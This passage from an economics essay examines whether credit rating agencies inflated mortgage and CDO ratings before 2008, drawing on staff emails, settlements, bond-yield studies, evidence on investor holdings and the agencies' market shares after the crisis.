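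There are two possible reasons. He and his co-authors favour Klein and Leffler's point that an agency with lower profits has less to lose, so it cares less about investors. The other is that competition makes a client's threat to leave more believable. A company with only two realistic choices may have to accept a strict rating from either, while one that can turn to a third agency can complain more effectively. Corporate ratings that became less accurate as Fitch grew would fit both explanations.

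Fitch's growth wasn't a controlled experiment, though, and it may have been fastest in industries whose prospects were improving or where investors had become less satisfied with only two ratings. Trends in corporate ratings also depend heavily on how one measures a company's risk. Ashcraft and colleagues mention an older study that found ratings becoming stricter over time, and a later one in which most of that trend disappeared after better controls for risk. We should expect a similar problem in judging whether ratings became too lenient as Fitch grew.

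Evidence from commercial mortgage securities, a closer market than corporate bonds, is limited. Ashcraft and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Cohen, who found that issuers' opportunities to shop for ratings, measured partly by each agency's market share, affected subordination in these securities. This suggests that competition can affect the size of a AAA tranche as well as a company's letter grade.

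If pleasing issuers is the problem, an agency paid by investors should do better. Efing and Hau describe a study by Cornaggia and Cornaggia that compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, a small agency paid by its subscribers, and found Rapid Ratings quicker and more accurate. But Moody's aims for stable ratings, so its slowness may reflect that aim as well as a conflict of interest. Rapid Ratings' company ratings are also weak evidence of how well a subscriber-funded agency would have rated a mortgage CDO.

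### What staff wrote

The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained many emails and memos from the agencies. Such documents sometimes show what people intended, which we can't learn from ratings data.

The S&P employee who complained of severe understaffing in October 2006 also feared a "downward spiral of morale, analytical leadership/quality and client service", according to Bar-Isaac and Shapiro. This is evidence that someone at S&P knew the quality of its work was at risk while revenue was still strong, but not that anyone approved a rating they thought was wrong.

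Still, the complaint weakens one version of honest error, in which the agencies did their best and misjudged house prices. An agency that knows it has too few analysts and keeps accepting deals has also decided how much to spend on accuracy. It could have turned business away, charged more, or required thicker cushions until it had time to study the loans properly, but any of these would have cost it money.

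Analysts also left the agencies for investment banks, which created another temptation. An analyst who earned far less than the banker on a deal might hope to work for that bank the next year, and being difficult about the deal could spoil the chance. The analyst would then have a personal reason to be lenient, even if the agency's managers wanted strict ratings. Departing analysts could also take their knowledge of the rating models to the banks.

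Issuers may have used that knowledge against the agencies. Ashcraft and colleagues cite a 2010 press report that New York's attorney general was investigating eight large issuers for manipulating ratings. The suspected methods included working backwards from the rating models, sometimes with help from former agency employees, and giving the agencies false information about the loans. If issuers did this, they deceived the agencies, which would support Michael Kanef's complaint that Moody's depended on data it couldn't verify. But an agency that knew issuers could study its model should have expected them to look for deals that the model would rate too highly.

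In another email published by the Senate subcommittee, an S&P employee doubted that the company could claim to be following its published methods. The employee, quoted by Ashcraft and colleagues, described the approach to structured finance as "inherently flexible and subjective" and much of the written criteria as "detailed and prescriptive". Flexibility was not improper in itself, since the agencies had openly said that ratings involved judgement, but investors who read the criteria would have expected the company to follow them. The email is consistent with Griffin and Tang's finding that the large upward adjustments to CDO ratings were undocumented.

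### How much a few emails can prove

We can't infer how analysts usually thought from a few dozen striking email quotations, because investigators choose the most damaging passages. If 1,000 employees each write 20 emails a day, they produce about five million in a working year. Someone searching that many messages for worry, cynicism or bad jokes will find some at any company, including one that does good work. An email may also be quoted without the reply in which a colleague corrected a misunderstanding or fixed the problem.

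The agencies' general defence, which Kanef and Sharma gave to Congress, was that the severity of the crash had surprised them. The emails above do little to contradict that, since neither writer claims to know that house prices will collapse.

Testimony from former staff has different weaknesses. Jerry Fons, a former Moody's executive, told Congress that the wish to keep or gain market share had made the agencies "willing participants" in rating shopping. He thought the large banks could easily play the agencies off against one another, because the deals were opaque and the winning agency earned high fees. Fons knew the business from the inside, but he gave his opinion after the crash, when everyone knew how badly the ratings had turned out. His account is more convincing because it agrees with evidence that doesn't depend on memory, such as the movement of S&P's AAA shares towards Moody's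 in the CDO data.

In July 2004 two S&P executives circulated a memo, quoted by Efing and Hau from the Justice Department's 2013 complaint against S&P, that set out a plan for setting the criteria used in structured finance. The plan gave a role to "Client Value Managers", whose job was to look after commercial relationships with clients. The people setting the criteria were to consult them for feedback from clients and include them when seeking the "market perspective". The memo deserves more weight than an isolated grievance because it sets out company procedure and so shows how S&P's management wanted the work done.

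The complaint gives only the government's side, and the memo can be read innocently. New criteria affect deals that issuers are already preparing, and issuers may spot practical mistakes that analysts have missed. Regulators also ask companies for comments before changing a rule, but they don't usually earn more when a company likes the result. S&P was asking the staff responsible for keeping clients happy to help discuss how strict to be with those clients. This was a strange arrangement for an agency whose defence was that it would never trade accuracy for fees.

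The memo's date is also suggestive, because risk-adjusted standards for subprime deals began to fall early the next year. But one S&P memo can't explain a change across the market, and the agency may have consulted clients informally for years before anyone wrote the procedure down.

When S&P settled the Justice Department's case in 2015, it admitted that its decisions about testing and introducing updates to its CDO model had depended partly on how the updates would affect its business with issuers. In a settlement two years later, Moody's acknowledged that it had used a more lenient standard for some structured products than the one it had published, and that it hadn't told the public about the difference. Neither company admitted breaking the law. Both had reasons to settle apart from the strength of the evidence, but each agreed to these facts with its lawyers checking the wording, so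 the admissions are much harder to dismiss than quotations that may have been taken out of context.

S&P's admission that it delayed a new model partly because of the effect on sales is the hardest piece of evidence to reconcile with honest error. A company may delay a model for the sake of accuracy, because it contains mistakes or needs more testing. The effect on sales has nothing to do with accuracy, and an investor relying on the rating had no way of knowing that it played a part. S&P did not admit, however, that business concerns decided the outcome or that a prompt update would have prevented the losses.

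Moody's motive is less clear from its admission, because its analysts may have believed that the more lenient standard was right. Even so, Moody's chose not to disclose that standard to investors, after telling them that its ratings meant the same thing across different kinds of securities. Anyone who interpreted a rating by the published standard would have thought the bond safer than Moody's own test required.

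An agency could be tempted to delay a model update even if it didn't expect a crash. Suppose its old model requires 18% subordination for a AAA rating and a better one would require 20%. On a billion-dollar deal, the new model turns $20 million of AAA bonds into lower-rated ones. The issuer would notice the cost immediately and might take the deal to another agency. Investors would probably notice nothing for years, because losses are unlikely to exceed 18% of the pool without a severe slump. An executive who thought such a slump was nearly impossible could easily decide that the update wasn't worth losing clients over.

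## Whether bond investors discounted the ratings

Investors who thought a AAA bond was riskier than its grade implied could have punished the lax rating before any losses occurred, by demanding a higher yield when they bought the bond. The issuer would then have gained less from the rating, and the agency would have had a sign that the market distrusted its work. If investors paid full price, the agencies had no warning from the market until borrowers stopped paying. Prices also help distinguish between explanations, because the theory of Bolton and colleagues depends on investors believing inflated ratings, while in Opp and colleagues' model an agency can sell inflated ratings even when investors don't believe them.

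### A test using yields

In 2005 Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned investors to "not rely solely on rating-agency assessments of credit risk". Adelino (2010), in *Essays on Securitization and the Resolution of Financial Distress*, tested whether buyers of mortgage bonds had looked beyond the ratings. If they hadn't, differences in yield between bonds with the same rating would say nothing about which ones would go bad. If they had studied the loans, the bonds that paid more at issue should have done worse later. In simplified form, he estimated

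chance of downgrade = f(β × yield spread + effect of rating + effect of quarter of issue + effect of maturity and bond type).

The yield spread is the extra interest a bond pays over a Treasury bond of similar maturity. The function f turns the sum into a probability. If investors knew nothing beyond the rating, β is zero. A positive β means they knew something more, though not necessarily that they distrusted the agencies. One grade covers a range of risks, so investors could distinguish safer bonds from riskier ones within it even if every rating was honest.

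The sample contains 67,412 securities from 5,712 mortgage deals issued between 2003 and 2007. Adelino followed their ratings until September 2008 and counted a downgrade only when a bond fell by a whole letter grade, such as from AA to A.

A deal usually had several AAA classes, and the lower-ranking ones paid more and were more exposed to downgrades. Investors could learn this from the contract without knowing anything about the mortgages. To avoid mistaking this for knowledge of the mortgages, Adelino used only the lowest-ranking AAA class from each pool when he tested AAA bonds.

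### What buyers knew below AAA

Across the whole sample, bonds with higher yields performed worse. Adelino compared a bond a quarter of the way up the range of yield spreads with one three-quarters of the way up, a gap of about 0.95 percentage points. The higher-yielding bond was 12% to 18% more likely to be downgraded and 23% to 33% more likely to fall to CC or lower, which he treated as default.

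All of this predictive power came from bonds rated below AAA. In the same comparison within single grades from AA to BB, higher-yielding bonds were 5% to 9% more likely to be downgraded than lower-yielding ones. If 40% of the lower-yielding bonds were downgraded, 42% to 44% of the higher-yielding ones would be. Buyers of these bonds knew a little that the ratings didn't show.

Investors did better when they clearly disagreed with the agencies. Adelino compared A-rated bonds that had unusually high yields with BBB-rated bonds that had unusually low ones. Investors seemed to consider the A-rated bonds riskier, and those bonds were downgraded more often. The gap was 11 percentage points, or 4 points after he controlled for maturity and other features. It was 16 to 26 points where the yields differed most.

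Investors in lower tranches also seem to have understood rating shopping. *Does the Market Understand Rating Shopping?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2016) found that among tranches below AAA, those with a single rating had higher losses than those with several. Yields at issue predicted losses on the tranches with one rating but not on the others. Buyers apparently did more of their own analysis when a tranche had only one rating. This makes it hard to explain the prices of lower tranches by assuming that investors ignored the possibility of hidden ratings.

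### Why AAA was different

For AAA bonds, Adelino found no reliable link between yield and later downgrades. In some estimates, higher-yielding bonds did better than lower-yielding ones. By September 2008 the agencies had downgraded 16% of the AAA tranches in his sample, so a lack of downgrades doesn't explain the result.

Yields did predict downgrades for two groups, AAA bonds from the largest quarter of deals and fixed-rate AAA bonds in the last quarter of his data. The second result suggests some caution, since the agencies downgraded many more AAA bonds after September 2008, and a longer sample might have shown that AAA investors knew slightly more than they seemed to. Downgrades also reflect the agencies' later opinions rather than investors' losses.

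Ghent, Torous and Valkanov (2016) avoid the second problem by looking at defaults. They found that AAA securities defaulted 17% more often for each standard deviation increase in the deal's complexity, yet more complex deals didn't pay higher yields. This supports Adelino's result and is evidence against the idea that AAA buyers at least demanded compensation for bonds they couldn't understand.

AAA buyers weren't completely indifferent to quality, though. He and colleagues found that large issuers' AAA bonds had higher yields during the boom. In *Are Lemons Sold First?*, Adelino, Gerardi and Hartman-Glaser (2016) report that deals made up of older mortgages sold at lower yields. Mortgages that lenders kept longer before selling tended to perform differently from those they sold quickly, so buyers could infer something about a loan's quality from its age. Investors could respond to a few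 visible signs like these and still be poor at identifying which AAA bonds would fail.

It may have been sensible for AAA buyers to rely on the rating without checking the loans. Suppose half of all deals are bad. The expected loss on AAA bonds is 0.12% in a bad deal and nothing in a good one, while on BBB bonds it is 8% in a bad deal and 2% in a good one. Compared with picking a deal at random, checking the loans and choosing a good deal saves half the difference on average. On a $10 million purchase, that is $6,000 for AAA bonds and $300,000 for BBB bonds. If the analysis costs $50,000, it is worthwhile only for the BBB buyer. It would also be worthwhile for a buyer of $100 million of AAA bonds, who would save $60,000, and this may be why yields were informative in the largest deals.

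This illustration follows a simple model of Adelino's, which assumes that investors care only about average losses. In practice, a AAA mortgage bond would fail in a slump, when its owner was probably losing money on everything else, so checking the bond was worth more than the model implies. He raises the possibility that another outside body could tell better AAA securities from worse ones, which was supposed to be the agencies' job.

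### How much prices followed ratings

Adelino's test shows whether investors could rank bonds with the same rating, but not whether they gave the ratings themselves too much weight. *Credit Ratings and Security Prices in the Subprime MBS Market* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2011) compares how strongly ratings affected prices with how well they predicted defaults.

Ratings were closely related to prices even after controlling for many features of the securities and loans. But the part of the ratings that those features didn't explain was much less closely related to defaults. For example, if a better rating made investors pay as if the risk of default were 2% instead of 4%, when the true risk for bonds with that rating was 3.6%, the rating would contain some information, but the price would respond to it five times as much as it should. Ashcraft and colleagues concluded that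 prices were too sensitive to ratings, though they called this evidence preliminary.

Investors could have found some of the missing information themselves. Ashcraft and colleagues showed in their earlier study that the poor record of low-documentation deals was visible in performance data published before the crisis. An investor who compared the performance of old deals with their ratings could have noticed this in time to demand more from new ones.

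However, excessive sensitivity to ratings doesn't prove that investors were naive. The recognition of DBRS showed that buyers will pay extra for a rating that satisfies a rule, and in the price data this looks the same as misplaced trust.

Investors might also have applied the same discount to every AAA mortgage bond, which wouldn't help predict which ones failed. There is some sign of this early in the boom, when Chernenko, Hanson and Sunderam (2015), in *Who Neglects Risk?*, show that AAA bonds from nontraditional securitisations (CDOs and securities backed by subprime or Alt-A loans) paid noticeably more than other AAA assets. By 2007 the yields on nontraditional securitisations had moved close to those on older kinds.

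The discount therefore shrank in the years when the agencies were loosening their standards. Even at the start, it may not have reflected doubts about the ratings. A bond that will fail only in a severe slump should pay more than one that might fail at any time, because the loss comes when investors can least afford it. In other work that Adelino cites, Coval, Jurek and Stafford found that senior structured bonds paid too little to compensate for this risk.

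### Four investors who would pay full price

Four kinds of investor could have bought an overrated AAA bond at the same price, each for a different reason. Each reason implies that a different group would hold the most of these bonds.

| Investor | Reason for paying full price | Who should hold the most |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Believes whatever the rating says | Buyers who can't analyse mortgages |
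| Bound by rules | Needs the rating to save capital or meet a requirement | Institutions short of capital |
| Investing other people's money | Gains from the extra yield while others bear the losses | Managers rewarded for high returns |
| Optimistic about housing | Shares the agencies' view that a national slump is very unlikely | People who have seen mostly rising prices |

Adelino's account of who owned AAA mortgage securities suggests that rules were an important reason for holding them. The government raised its targets for the affordable home loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two large government-sponsored mortgage companies, had to finance. By one press account he cites, they then bought up to $424 billion of subprime securities between 2004 and 2006. About 99% of the securities Fannie Mae bought were AAA. Banks also set up separate vehicles that borrowed cheaply short-term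 to invest in longer-term bonds. If a bank had to take these assets back onto its own books, it would need the least capital for AAA securities, which made up about 94% of the assets in the American banks' vehicles.

These buyers may also have been naive. Two German banks, IKB and Landesbank Sachsen, got into serious trouble through their vehicles, which makes it less likely that they understood the risk and were simply saving capital.

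### Insurers

Insurance companies provide a better test, because researchers can see which insurers bought which bonds. Merrill, Nadauld and Strahan (2019), in *Final Demand for Structured Finance Securities*, studied life insurers with unrealised losses caused by low interest rates in the early 2000s. Highly rated structured securities paid more than other bonds with similar ratings, but the rules required no extra capital for their greater exposure to a general slump. An insurer short of capital could therefore earn more by buying them, without raising more capital.

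Life insurers that suffered losses from low interest rates increased their holdings of highly rated structured securities. Naivety alone doesn't easily explain this, since these insurers had no obvious reason to trust the agencies more than other buyers did. The incentive described in *Final Demand for Structured Finance Securities* applies equally to banks, but the paper's evidence comes from insurers, so it can't show how much of the banks' demand had the same cause.

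Chernenko, Hanson and Sunderam (2014), in *The Rise and Fall of Demand for Securitizations*, found a similar pattern among the 100 largest insurers, which held almost 90% of the industry's assets. Those with little capital owned more nontraditional securitisations. But shareholders in a weak insurer have another reason to take risks, because they keep the profit if the bonds pay off, while creditors and policyholders bear much of the loss if the insurer fails. The holdings of weak insurers therefore don't show whether they bought the bonds because of capital rules or because others would bear much of the loss.

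Insurers that hired outside managers to run their bond portfolios also held more of these securities. Chernenko and colleagues think that small insurers may have lacked the expertise to buy them directly, so they had to trust managers whose interests differed from theirs. The managers may also have had the skill to buy complicated bonds that the insurers would otherwise have avoided.

Insurers had good reason to distrust the ratings of structured bonds after 2008, but their later purchases suggest that capital rules can encourage such buying anyway. *Insurance companies and the growth of corporate loans securitization* (2022) found that insurers again sought higher yields, this time in securities backed by corporate loans, especially the investment-grade mezzanine tranches. The paper attributes this to capital rules that treat different risks too much alike.

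### Mutual funds

Mutual funds don't face the capital rules that apply to insurers, so those rules can't explain their purchases. In 2003, experienced and inexperienced fund managers both had about 3% of their portfolios in nontraditional securitisations. By 2007 the inexperienced managers had 8.5% and the experienced managers 4.5%, according to Chernenko and colleagues. The inexperienced managers also bought riskier tranches with lower ratings and higher yields. A manager who trusted the agencies would have known from the ratings that these tranches were riskier, so the inexperienced managers' choices seem to reflect optimism more than trust in the ratings.

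Local house prices seem to have influenced inexperienced managers, who bought more if prices near them had risen quickly. Managers who had worked through the turmoil of 1998, when Russia defaulted and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management failed, bought less, particularly if their own funds had done badly. Only 31% of the managers active in 2007 had that experience. The 1998 losses had nothing to do with American mortgages, so these managers probably learned a more general caution, which could have included some scepticism about ratings.

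Fund managers may also have bought securitisations because high returns attract new customers and larger fees. Chernenko and colleagues tested this by comparing ordinary mutual funds with funds sold inside insurance products called variable annuities. Customers of variable annuity funds respond less to performance, so their managers gain less from taking risks. When one person managed both kinds of fund with the same objective, the funds' holdings were similar. This is good evidence that the incentive didn't drive the purchases, although a manager might also use one strategy for both funds to save effort.

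Manconi, Massa and Yasuda, in *The Behavior of Intoxicated Investors*, did find that funds held more securitised bonds when their managers' pay depended more on performance. This doesn't directly contradict the other result, which concerns customers' response to returns. But together the two results make it unsafe to conclude that mutual funds bought these securities only because of optimism.

Chernenko and colleagues call their 2014 work largely descriptive. Insurers and mutual funds together owned less than 30% of corporate bonds and private securitisations, and their share of the nontraditional market shrank as the boom went on. We know much less about the other buyers, including the foreign banks that took large losses.

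The holdings data show that no single type of investor accounts for the demand. Capital shortages help explain what insurers bought, and personal experience helps explain what fund managers bought. It is much harder to separate naive buyers of AAA bonds from optimistic ones, because both would have expected to get their money back. Doing so would require evidence of how they reacted to a warning about the rating that had nothing to do with house prices, such as news that an issuer had hidden a stricter opinion. AAA buyers rarely had even an obvious warning sign, such as a lone rating or a disagreement between ratings. A study by He and colleagues found that 93% of AAA mortgage tranches had two or three AAA ratings, and that these agreed 97% of the time.

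Investor pressure may have caused that agreement. In an abstract for a 2013 talk at the Tinbergen Institute, Jun Qian suggested that agencies might have catered to buyers who couldn't purchase a tranche without several AAA ratings. Investors may think such a rule provides a second check, but it gives the second agency a strong reason to agree with the first.

### Could a partial discount have disciplined anyone?

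A fairly small discount could have removed the benefit of a lax rating. Suppose a lenient agency allows a billion-dollar deal to have $880 million of AAA bonds instead of $850 million, and lower-rated bonds cost the issuer one percentage point more in interest. The issuer saves $300,000 a year on the extra $30 million. AAA investors could cancel that saving by demanding another 0.034 percentage points on all $880 million. If only the buyers of the $120 million of lower-rated bonds reacted, they would have to demand another 0.25 points.

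To discipline the agencies, investors would also have to discount lax agencies' ratings more than strict agencies' ratings. If they demand an extra 0.034 points on every AAA mortgage bond, an issuer can't avoid that cost by hiring a stricter agency, so it still prefers the lenient rating, which saves it $300,000. An agency therefore gains nothing by becoming stricter. Investors in lower tranches did distinguish between deals, but about 90% of the money in Adelino's sample was in AAA bonds, whose yields mostly didn't reflect those differences.

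Many buyers would also have responded to a discount by buying more. An insurer that needs the same capital for two AAA bonds has a reason to choose the one with the higher yield, even if it knows that bond is riskier. CDO arrangers also had a reason to seek mortgage bonds with high yields for their ratings, since those ratings determined how much of a CDO could be rated AAA. A sceptical investor who demanded a higher yield on an overrated BBB bond could easily be outbid by a CDO that would accept a lower one. The arranger could then repackage the bond and sell most of the risk to AAA investors, and the prices they paid showed little sign that they had checked that risk.

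## What the agencies lost after 2008

Investors who had paid full price for bad mortgage ratings could still punish the agencies by no longer relying on them. In Klein and Leffler's theory, the fear of losing customers keeps a seller honest, so it matters how many customers the agencies lost.

### A closed market or lost trust?

The table shows Moody's revenue, rounded from its published accounts.

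| Year | Revenue of the whole company | Structured-finance ratings | All other ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | $2.04 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 2007 | $2.26 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 2008 | $1.76 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 2009 | $1.80 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 2010 | $2.03 billion | $0.3 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 2011 | $2.28 billion | $0.3 billion | $1.2 billion |

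Between 2007 and 2009, Moody's structured-finance revenue fell by about $600 million, more than its total revenue did. Fees from all other ratings were about the same in 2009 as in 2007, and by 2010 they were roughly a quarter higher. The fall in structured-finance revenue seems to have had less to do with a loss of trust in Moody's than with a lack of securities to rate, since hardly anyone was issuing subprime bonds or CDOs. However, companies sold a great many bonds in 2009 and 2010 while banks were reluctant to lend, and the fees from rating them could have hidden some loss of trust.

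Moody's profit after tax fell from $702 million in 2007 to $402 million in 2009, when its operating profit was still 38% of revenue. Its shares fell much more steeply than the stock market, from about $75 in early 2007 to about $16 in March 2009, but were back above their old peak by the end of 2013. According to Moody's *Form 10-K* (2026), the company was worth about $87 billion in June 2025, roughly four times its value at the 2007 peak.

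Fitch has no share price, but the media company Hearst bought it in stages, and the prices show how its value changed. Hearst paid $592 million for a fifth of Fitch in 2006 and $2.8 billion, almost five times as much, for the last fifth in 2018. Fitch would not have gained so much value if it had lost its credibility.

The SEC's staff report on the industry (2025) puts 2023 ratings revenue at $2.9 billion for Moody's and $3.3 billion for S&P. Moody's figure was 63% higher than in 2007, or about 11% higher after inflation, even though 2023 was a poor year for new bonds. In the first half of 2024, revenue grew by 35% at Moody's and 31% at S&P. S&P's parent credited its growth in 2023 partly to "improved contract terms", which an agency that needed to win back customers would have struggled to get. Moody's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) puts the whole company's revenue at a record $7.7 billion,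 though much of that comes from selling data and software.

### Where the big agencies lost ground

In 2007 the three large agencies had issued 98.8% of outstanding ratings from recognised agencies. Their share was 96.5% at the end of 2012, according to Carrier Management (2013), and 94.15% at the end of 2023. More than three-quarters of those ratings are for government bonds, many of them small municipal issues, so the overall share mainly reflects that market. Excluding government bonds, the three had about 79%. Their share of the industry's revenue fell from 94.7% in 2012 to 91.9% in 2023.

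The three largest agencies lost the most market share in structured finance. In 2012 they had 91% of outstanding ratings on asset-backed securities, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *S&P, Moody's and Fitch Dominate Ratings Market* (2012). By the end of 2023 they had 67%, although part of that fall came from DBRS moving some of its ratings into this category from another. The main gainers were DBRS and Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), which entered the business after the crisis.

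The SEC also reports the share of newly issued debt that each agency rated. The next table covers American mortgage securities and, for comparison, collateralized loan obligations (CLOs), which are CDOs backed by loans to companies. The columns add up to more than 100% because most deals have several ratings.

| Agency | Mortgage securities, 2022 | Mortgage securities, 2023 | Mortgage securities, first half of 2024 | CLOs, 2023 |
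|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitch | 43.1% | 70.0% | 62.6% | 41.9% |
| DBRS | 36.9% | 44.1% | 46.0% | 0% |
| KBRA | 53.1% | 41.2% | 42.5% | 1.5% |
| S&P | 19.6% | 11.3% | 14.8% | 57.2% |
| Moody's | 33.6% | 7.3% | 12.9% | 50.2% |

Moody's and S&P appear to have lost business where their ratings had performed badly. They rate few new mortgage securities but still dominate CLOs, where their older ratings held up much better. KBRA rated the most mortgage securities in 2025, according to *Kroll Stays Ahead in MBS, Fitch Gains Ground in ABS* (Bancroft, 2026).

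But distrust doesn't explain which agency lost business or when. Fitch rated fewer of the boom's deals than its two rivals, but it also gave top ratings to mortgage securities that collapsed, and it rated 70% of the market in 2023. The share rated by Moody's fell from a third to 7% in a single year, fifteen years after the crisis, when investors had learned nothing new about its record from 2006. Issuers choose the agencies, so Moody's more likely lost business because it asked for more protection than its rivals or charged more.

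The loss also cost them little. Agencies rated $62 billion of mortgage securities in 2023, compared with more than $1 trillion a year in 2005 and 2006. Most new American mortgages now carry a guarantee from a government-backed agency, so people who invest in them don't depend on a rating of the loans. We therefore can't tell whether investors would have trusted Moody's and S&P to rate another trillion dollars of subprime bonds.

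In corporate bonds, written rules helped protect the large agencies. The SEC notes that many investment guidelines require ratings from named agencies, usually S&P, Moody's and Fitch, and that some bond indexes do the same. CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, sued all three over mortgage-related ratings and collected $125 million from S&P and $130 million from Moody's. According to an opinion piece in Open Banker, it still accepts only those three agencies' ratings in several of its investment programmes.

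### What the settlements cost

The agencies' largest losses outside the market came from lawsuits. The table compares each payment with the agency's operating profit in 2015, which was about $1.1 billion for S&P's ratings business and about $1.5 billion for Moody's as a whole.

| Date | Agency | Paid to | Amount | Equivalent in operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | S&P | SEC, New York and Massachusetts | $77 million | 4 weeks |
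| February 2015 | S&P | Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia | $1,375 million | 15 months |
| February 2015 | S&P | CalPERS | $125 million | 6 weeks |
| March 2016 | Moody's | CalPERS | $130 million | 5 weeks |
| January 2017 | Moody's | Justice Department, 21 states and the District of Columbia | $864 million | 7 months |

The Justice Department called its half of the main S&P settlement, $687.5 million, the largest penalty of its type a rating agency had ever paid. The department had originally demanded $5 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *S&P to pay $1.37 billion to settle charges over crisis-era ratings* (2015). Moody's paid $437.5 million to the federal government and $426.3 million to the states, according to the Los Angeles Times (2017).

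These sums were large enough to give S&P's parent a small loss for 2014, and Moody's profit after tax dropped from $941 million in 2015 to $267 million in 2016. When news of the federal lawsuit broke in February 2013, shares in S&P's parent lost more than a fifth of their value, over $3 billion, in two days, so shareholders feared a much larger penalty than the company eventually paid.

The penalties may have been too small to deter anyone. Even if an executive at Moody's had known in early 2007 that the company would pay $864 million ten years later, that payment was then worth only about $300 million, at a cost of capital of 11%, which is close to Hunt's estimate for Moody's. Moody's earned roughly $3 billion from structured finance between 2004 and 2007. If stricter standards would have lost it more than a tenth of that business, lax standards were more profitable even after the penalty,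 ignoring the cost of rating the extra deals. In reality, the executive couldn't be certain of any penalty, and shareholders in 2017 would bear most of it.

### How S&P won back commercial mortgages

The smallest settlement in the table came with a ban. The events behind it involved conduit CMBS, which are backed by many commercial property loans to different borrowers. These events are the closest thing we have to an experiment on what happens when a rating agency loses its reputation.

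According to the SEC, in 2011 S&P rated several conduit deals, which are bonds backed by pools of commercial mortgages, with an easier test of whether a property's income would cover its loan payments than the one it had told investors it was using. S&P noticed the discrepancy that July and withdrew its preliminary ratings, which forced Goldman Sachs and Citigroup to abandon a $1.5 billion deal days before it was due to close. Issuers then largely stopped hiring S&P to rate conduit deals.

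Baghai and Becker (2020) found in *Reputations and Credit Ratings* that S&P then gave more generous ratings than its competitors did, and that this helped it regain market share. If an agency's business depends on investors' trust, S&P should have tried to recover by being unusually careful.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that agencies repair a damaged reputation by being strict. It fits Frenkel's argument that an agency also has a reputation among issuers, who want leniency. Issuers take a risk when they hire an agency that has withdrawn a rating days before a sale, and the agency can make up for that with generous ratings. The study covers only one agency in one market, though, and S&P may have believed its earlier standards had become too severe.

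In January 2015 the SEC barred S&P from rating new conduit CMBS for a year. It also found that S&P had promoted its new criteria in 2012 with a misleading article claiming that the ratings could withstand losses like those of the Great Depression. The ban didn't do lasting damage. According to the SEC, S&P rated 41% of conduit CMBS by value in 2022 and 51% in 2023. KBRA and Fitch each rated all of them in 2023.

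### Did corporate ratings improve?

The agencies may have been more careful where they had more to protect. In *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings*, DeHaan (2017) found that corporate ratings performed better after the crisis, but that participants in the debt markets relied on them less. Hunt had doubted that distrust would spread from structured products to an agency's older business, but this result suggests that some of it did. It also suggests that the agencies responded by doing better work, as the defence from reputation implies they should.

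The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, the main American reform after the crisis, made rating agencies easier to sue and to fine. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found that corporate ratings were lower after the act but no more accurate. The agencies gave more false warnings, meaning junk ratings for companies that didn't default within a year, and bond and share prices reacted less to their downgrades.

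Both studies could be right, depending on which mistakes one counts. Suppose an agency rates 1,000 companies, of which 20 will default within a year. Under its old standard, it rates 100 companies as junk, and 14 of those default. Under a stricter standard, it rates 150 as junk, and 18 default. The agency now catches 90% of defaults instead of 70%, but it also gives 132 false warnings instead of 86, and a junk rating is slightly weaker evidence that a company will default.

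Dimitrov and his co-authors explain their result with a theory of advisers who fear looking biased. If everyone suspects an agency of favouring issuers, a high rating harms its reputation even when the rating is correct, so the agency gives lower ratings than it believes are right. The effect was stronger in industries where Fitch had a small market share, and where Moody's and S&P therefore had more future profit to protect. So the agencies did care about their reputation with corporate bond investors, but this didn't make their ratings more informative.

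The years after 2009 were also unusual. Defaults fell quickly as the economy recovered and interest rates stayed near zero, so many reasonable warnings would have proved false. Dimitrov and his co-authors controlled for the business cycle, but the recovery had no close precedent, and it is hard to be sure the controls were adequate.

### New agencies and old habits

New agencies that had played no part in the crisis had an excellent opportunity to offer better ratings of structured products, if investors wanted them. In *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall*, Flynn and Ghent (2018) studied the agencies that entered this market after the crisis. They expected the temptation to inflate ratings to be weak because fees were low and the incumbents' reputation was terrible.

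The entrants nevertheless gave higher ratings than the incumbents. The difference was largest for interest-only tranches, whose owners receive interest from the loans but none of the principal. As the entrants won more of a market, the incumbents' ratings there became more generous too. One would expect this from catering, and it resembles what Griffin and colleagues found when Moody's and S&P rated the same CDOs.

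The incumbents became more generous in the markets where they were losing business. They may sometimes have been too harsh, and the entrants right, especially so soon after a crisis that had embarrassed the incumbents, but that wouldn't explain why they became more generous in those markets in particular.

Entrants have done well with newer products since then. In 2022 and 2023, DBRS and KBRA each rated between 43% and 55% of securities backed by unsecured consumer loans, including loans made through online lending platforms, according to the SEC. None of the big three rated more than about a quarter. Investors seem to have accepted ratings of a new product from agencies that hadn't shown they could rate it, as Hunt predicted, but he didn't predict that the established agencies would have so little advantage.

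American regulators haven't always made entry easier. An agency may not rate bonds at the request of a client that supplied 10% or more of its revenue in the previous year, a limit that small agencies reach much sooner than large ones. The SEC once gave KBRA a temporary exemption. In March 2026 it refused one to Egan-Jones, a small agency that gets most of its business from investors, and Egan-Jones (2026) complained that the decision stifled competition. In August 2026 the SEC also refused to recognise the firm's ratings of government bonds and asset-backed securities, because its application had given inaccurate information about the latter (Corso, 2026, *SEC Rejects Egan-Jones' Bid To Rate Gov't Securities, ABS*). Both refusals may have been correct, since dependence on one client is what made the large mortgage issuers dangerous, but they leave investors with fewer alternatives to the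 big three.

### Taking ratings out of the rules

Congress largely followed Partnoy's advice in the Dodd-Frank Act. Section 939A required federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their regulations and find other measures of risk. Bank regulators, for example, replaced ratings of securitisations with a formula based on the capital requirement for the underlying loans, the share of those loans in arrears and the tranche's position in the deal.

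Partnoy's theory predicted that the agencies' fee revenue would fall once they lost their regulatory licence. It grew instead, but Congress had removed only part of the licence. State insurance regulators and bank regulators in most other countries kept using ratings, and private investment guidelines didn't change. The growth therefore counts against a narrow version of Partnoy's theory, in which the revenue depended mostly on American federal rules, but not against a broader version that includes these other uses of ratings.

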